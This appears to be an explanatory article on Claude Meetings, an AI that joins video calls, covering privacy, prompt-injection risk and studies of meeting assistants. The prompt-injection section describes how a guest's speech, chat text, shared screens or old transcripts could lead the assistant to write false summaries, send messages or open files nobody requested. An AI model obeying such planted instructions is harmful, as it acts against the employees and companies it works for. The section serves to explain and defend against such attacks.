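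Anthropic doesn't describe a way to see an answer privately before Claude posts it. A private preview would prevent most of these accidents, but it would slow every answer a little. Without one, it's safer to look up sensitive figures in a separate Claude chat and then tell the others what they need to know.

The information can also spread beyond the chat. If Claude adds the caterer's discount to the plan, it reaches invited colleagues who skipped the call. Anyone who regrets an answer should therefore also check the documents from the call.

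### Instructions from the wrong people

Prompt injection happens when an AI system wrongly treats text or speech from a third party as an instruction. A model receives its user's requests together with the material it is working on and can't always tell them apart.

Misleading instructions are harder to guard against in meetings because Claude's job on a call is to act on what people say, so it can't simply ignore every instruction. Instructions can reach it through speech, the chat or a shared screen, which may show an email or web page that nobody on the call wrote. Keeping Claude out of calls with guests removes an obvious source of risk, but some remains on internal calls.

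When a company allows guests on a call, Anthropic includes what they say in the notes and transcript. Weeks later, an employee might ask Claude to go through that meeting and handle the follow-up. Claude would then be reading the guest's words while working for someone with access to company files.

If Claude mistook the guest's words for part of the employee's request, it might put false information in a summary, or send a message or open a file that the employee never asked for. By then the guest will have left, and the employee may not have been on the call.

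Permissions limit the damage. Claude can't use a service that the employee hasn't connected, and an organization can require approval for risky actions. But approval helps only if Claude asks at the right moment and the employee reads the request. Claude may not ask if an earlier approval already covers the action, and an employee with twenty follow-up tasks to clear is likely to approve the next one without much thought.

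A complete fix may not be possible, as the title of *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) suggests, but models can still resist particular attempts. In one of the study's tests, an AI agent that handled a person's email received a message about an arrangement it had no record of. The agent sent nothing and told the person about the message. A company would want Claude to do roughly the same with a strange request in a transcript.

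AI companies can measure how well a model resists planted instructions by putting some in test material and counting how often the model follows them. A customer who sees such a score for a Claude model should check what the test involved. A test that uses only emails doesn't cover an instruction spoken in the middle of an argument, text that appears on a shared screen for a few seconds, a transcript that Claude reads a month later, or a call on which eight people are all allowed to give Claude work.

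Anthropic also hasn't disclosed which model runs Claude Meetings, so a good score for Opus 5.5, for example, may not apply. The security and privacy section of its announcement includes no figure for how well the feature resists being misled.

A company that wants Claude on client calls could ask Anthropic for results from tests on meetings, including tests in which Claude returns to an old transcript. Until then, employees can give Claude follow-up tasks one at a time if the transcript includes guests, and check each message before Claude sends it. This takes longer than handing over the whole list, but it makes it much easier to notice an action nobody asked for.

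## Do AI participants make meetings better?

Anthropic promises that with Claude Meetings, nobody on the call has to take notes, the team gets a recap and a list of action items, and some of the work is under way before the call ends. Its announcement includes no measurements of these benefits, so the best evidence comes from studies of other tools. The largest experiment tested a tool that could only transcribe meetings, summarize them and answer questions about them.

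### Less note-taking, but no shorter meetings

That tool was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Copilot for six months. The researchers compared the two groups' activity in Outlook, Teams (Microsoft's video-call program) and Word. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

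Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in Outlook or Word, so they presumably found it useful there. But they didn't spend less time in meetings. In the table, "regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Measure | Average before | Effect of having Copilot | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours a week | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours a week | 5 minutes more (not significant) | 11 minutes more (not significant) |
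| Meetings joined late or left early | 31% | 0.5 points more | 1.1 points more (not significant) |
| Time to finish a document written with colleagues | 12 days | 1.7 days less | 3 days less |
| Time to finish a document written alone | 6.6 days | No significant change | No significant change |

The experiment was large enough to detect a modest saving in meeting time. Given the margin of error, having Copilot probably led people to spend between half a minute less and ten minutes more in meetings per week, on average.

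Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the difference between email and meetings. A worker can change how they handle their own inbox, but can't shorten a meeting unless colleagues agree. Typically, only about 12% of a worker's closest colleagues also had Copilot. The researchers found no clear difference on teams where more people had it, but even on those teams, an average of only 37% did.

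Claude Meetings gives everyone on the call the same assistant, which removes part of that obstacle. A team could agree to end a call early because Claude has already written up the decisions. The Copilot experiment can't show how often teams would do that.

The effect also varied widely between firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, covered 56 firms. At six of them, workers with Copilot spent 26 more minutes per week in meetings (up 13%), while at about as many others they spent 25 fewer (down 9%). The researchers grouped these firms by their results, so the figures probably exaggerate the typical effect, but they suggest that some firms used Copilot to cut meetings while others moved more work into them.

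Neither analysis measured note-taking. The records show how long someone was on a call, but not whether they spent it typing notes or taking part. If one person on a six-person call no longer has to take notes, they can join the discussion fully, even if the call still lasts an hour. Claude Meetings should have the same benefit, since Claude also writes the notes, provided the team doesn't spend the time saved correcting them.

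### Better follow-up is harder to show

Regular Copilot users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, which is the most encouraging result for follow-up. Documents they wrote alone took as long as before. The researchers suggest that people may have used Copilot to keep up with colleagues' edits and unfinished tasks.

It's unclear how much meeting recaps contributed, because the same workers also had Copilot in Word and Outlook. The researchers never saw the documents, so they couldn't judge the quality of those finished faster.

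Copilot could also list follow-up tasks from a meeting, but the experiment didn't track whether anyone did them. A list may remind people what they promised to do, or they may never read it. A team could test this by counting how many action items people finish within a week, first for a month without Claude and then for a month with it.

*Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023) argues that a recap's value depends on what each person needs, the organization's culture and people's experience with technology. The researchers built two kinds of recap, one with highlights and one with a hierarchy of topics, and interviewed seven Microsoft employees about using them for real meetings. A study this small can help designers improve recaps, but it can't establish that recaps help people get more work done.

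Claude Meetings gives every invited colleague the same page. The person booking the venue for a customer event may need only the date and budget, while a colleague who missed the call may need the reasons for them. People can ask Claude for the part they need, but only if they know it exists.

### Getting work done during the call

One Copilot customer described a way of working similar to the one Anthropic has in mind. Its staff used to write some documents by taking turns adding parts. Now they meet to discuss the topic, and Copilot drafts the document from the transcript. Dillon and colleagues mention this in a footnote and don't report whether it saved time.

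Claude can produce the draft before the call ends, while everyone is there to correct it. But if six people spend an extra 20 minutes improving the event plan together, they use two hours of working time. If one of them could have written the plan alone in an hour, the team has lost an hour, unless the joint draft prevents a misunderstanding later. A fair test would count the time everyone spends on the document, during the call and afterwards.

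The evidence is better on whether an assistant that supplies facts can improve a group's decisions. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which small groups chose players for a fantasy baseball team. Half of the trials included an "Infobot" that answered questions about player statistics. With the bot, group members contributed more equally, and 85% of participants agreed that its information had made their group's decisions stronger. The experiment didn't properly test whether the decisions were better.

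The Infobot is fairly similar to Claude, because both answer when someone asks and everyone sees the reply. In their new experiment, Schumann and colleagues tested an assistant called Scout that could also search the web and post information without being asked. Groups of four or five baseball fans had four and a half minutes in a typed chat to predict something about an upcoming game. The experiment covered 34 games, and half of the groups answering each question had Scout.

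Groups with Scout picked the winning team 76% of the time, compared with 60% for groups without it. Their average error, which also accounted for the margin of victory, was 25% lower. Scout made no significant difference when groups predicted whether total runs would be above or below the betting line. The researchers think participants knew too little about that kind of bet to use the extra facts.

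If they are right, an assistant helps most when people already understand the subject. When it gives last year's catering cost, a finance director may know that prices have since risen and the figure is misleading, while a new colleague may copy it into the plan.

The result is promising, but when the researchers analyzed both kinds of prediction together, the improvement in picking winners was no longer statistically significant. Three of the four authors work at Unanimous AI, which makes Scout and the chat platform. The participants were strangers typing about baseball. Much of Scout's advantage may have come from looking up current statistics, which a colleague with a search engine could do too. Claude's advantage would be greater when the answer is in company files that take a colleague longer to search.

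### Should an assistant interrupt?

In Anthropic's example, Claude answers only when asked, so a mistake that nobody notices can go uncorrected.

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that does speak up. In 14 Zoom sessions, 23 people in total discussed a research paper that the assistant also had. The researcher leading each session deliberately made false statements about the paper. The assistant normally waited briefly to see whether someone would correct a mistake, then corrected it aloud.

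The sessions produced 223 mistakes and open questions. Jarvis prepared a response to 155 of them, people settled 19 first, and 49 went unresolved. Of the 164 responses Jarvis prepared in total, 148 matched the paper, 15 were partly right, and one, which it never spoke, was wrong.

These are good results, but the researchers ran no sessions without Jarvis, so they can't show how many mistakes people would have caught on their own. The participants also knew that someone would plant errors, and may have left the corrections to Jarvis. Checking statements against one paper is much easier than checking a budget discussion against a company's files, which may include several versions of the same spreadsheet.

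Participants differed on how Jarvis should interrupt. Ten preferred it to raise its hand in Zoom and wait for permission, five preferred it to just speak, and eight said it depended. When Jarvis raised its hand, the group gave permission within 6.5 seconds half of the time, but one wait in ten lasted more than 50 seconds. In one case the group had already moved on, and Jarvis answered the old question anyway.

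Claude's written answers are easier to ignore than spoken ones, but it is still hard to choose the right moment for them. For *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), 89 people held typed conversations in groups of two to four, then wrote factual messages that could have helped. Everyone in the group judged when each message should have appeared, if at all. When people saw the others' choices and reconsidered their own, they kept their original moment 85% of the time. A team may therefore struggle to agree on when Claude should interrupt, even after talking about it.

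*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), a paper on designing AI agents for more inclusive meetings, cites an earlier field study of a workplace assistant. That study found that interrupting people was risky, especially when they had full schedules.

### Attendance, attention and candor

In the Copilot experiment, the tool had very little effect on attendance, even though a recap gives people a reason to skip the meeting. The share of meetings that people joined more than five minutes late or left more than five minutes early rose by half a percentage point. According to the earlier analysis, people with Copilot attended about as many scheduled meetings as before.

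Claude Meetings could have a larger effect than Copilot did, because its recap goes to every invited colleague, even those who didn't attend. In the Copilot experiment, most people's colleagues didn't have the tool, so whole teams had less reason to rely on it. A few absences might even help, if the people who stay away had nothing to contribute. But the meeting suffers if the only person who knows the venue's safety rules reads the notes instead of attending.

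Documents that change during a call could also distract people from the conversation. In some parts of each Jarvis session, Jarvis displayed the page it was citing and highlighted the relevant sentence, and participants rated the discussion no harder to follow than without it. But following a plan that Claude and three colleagues are all editing takes much more attention than reading one highlighted sentence. People also have to open Claude's documents on the meeting page, away from the call. A team can limit the distraction by asking one person to watch the document and raise any problems.

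None of these experiments measured whether people speak less freely when software transcribes them. In the baseball chats, people sent 0.66 messages per minute with or without Scout. But strangers discussing baseball have little to hide, and a typed chat leaves a record anyway.

The Jarvis participants most often said they would use an assistant in routine work meetings, such as team and lab meetings. They most often didn't want one on formal or high-stakes occasions, such as interviews and presentations, followed by private conversations with family and friends. These preferences suggest that a team shouldn't judge Claude's effect on a difficult conversation by how well it works in a planning call, though they don't prove that people would hold back in an interview.

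A team can't find this problem in its transcripts, which don't record what people decided not to say. If a designer thinks the event is a waste of money but keeps quiet because Claude is listening, the notes will show agreement. An anonymous survey would be a better way to detect it.

### Will people check the notes?

An assistant saves less time if people check everything it writes, but more errors get through if they don't. The Jarvis sessions suggest that making sources easy to see helps people check answers. Of the 23 participants, 8 reported looking at the source of an answer before Jarvis displayed its sources, and 18 reported doing so afterward. Their average rating for how well they could check an answer rose from 2.3 to 4.7 out of 5.

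Participants always saw the version without sources first, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to Jarvis. They were also in a study about catching mistakes, which probably made them more careful than people in an ordinary meeting.

Trust rose by almost as much, from 2.5 to 4.7. The higher trust is reasonable when the source supports the answer, as it did in 84 of the 87 cases with a citation. It could be a problem if people start to trust an answer because it has a source and stop reading the source.

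For Claude Meetings, the equivalent would be linking each decision in the notes to the relevant line of the transcript and each figure in the chat to the original file. Anthropic's event example includes neither kind of link. Without them, a colleague has to search the transcript for where the team agreed on the budget, and many people won't bother.

### Early reactions to Claude Meetings

Claude Meetings attracted some attention in its first days. らぼまる's *Claude Meetings、ベータ開始 Claudeがビデオ会議に参加* (2026), an article on a Japanese AI news site, reports that a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had 109 points and 87 comments in mid-November. Points are votes for a story, so they measure readers' interest in the subject, not their approval of the product.

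Named customers don't seem to have published detailed reviews yet, and early press opinions are mostly about the announcements. Vonk's favorable comparison with Claude Code was about the whole 10 November launch, and it applies more to the documents and whiteboards than to the notes.

Tamás Koi was less impressed in *Itt a meetingek eminens résztvevője, a Claude Meetings* (2026), an article on the Hungarian technology site HWSW. Koi wrote that Claude Meetings mostly does what Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini can already do in meetings, and that Anthropic, unlike Microsoft and Google, has no meeting platform of its own and so has to fit its assistant into theirs.

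Koi wrote the day before the beta opened, so this judgment is based on the announcement. It is fair about notes, recaps and answering questions, since Copilot already did all three during the experiment in 2023 and 2024. A company that already gets notes from Gemini in Google Meet would gain little from a second set. Claude's value to that company would have to come from the documents it builds during calls and the answers it finds in the company's other tools.
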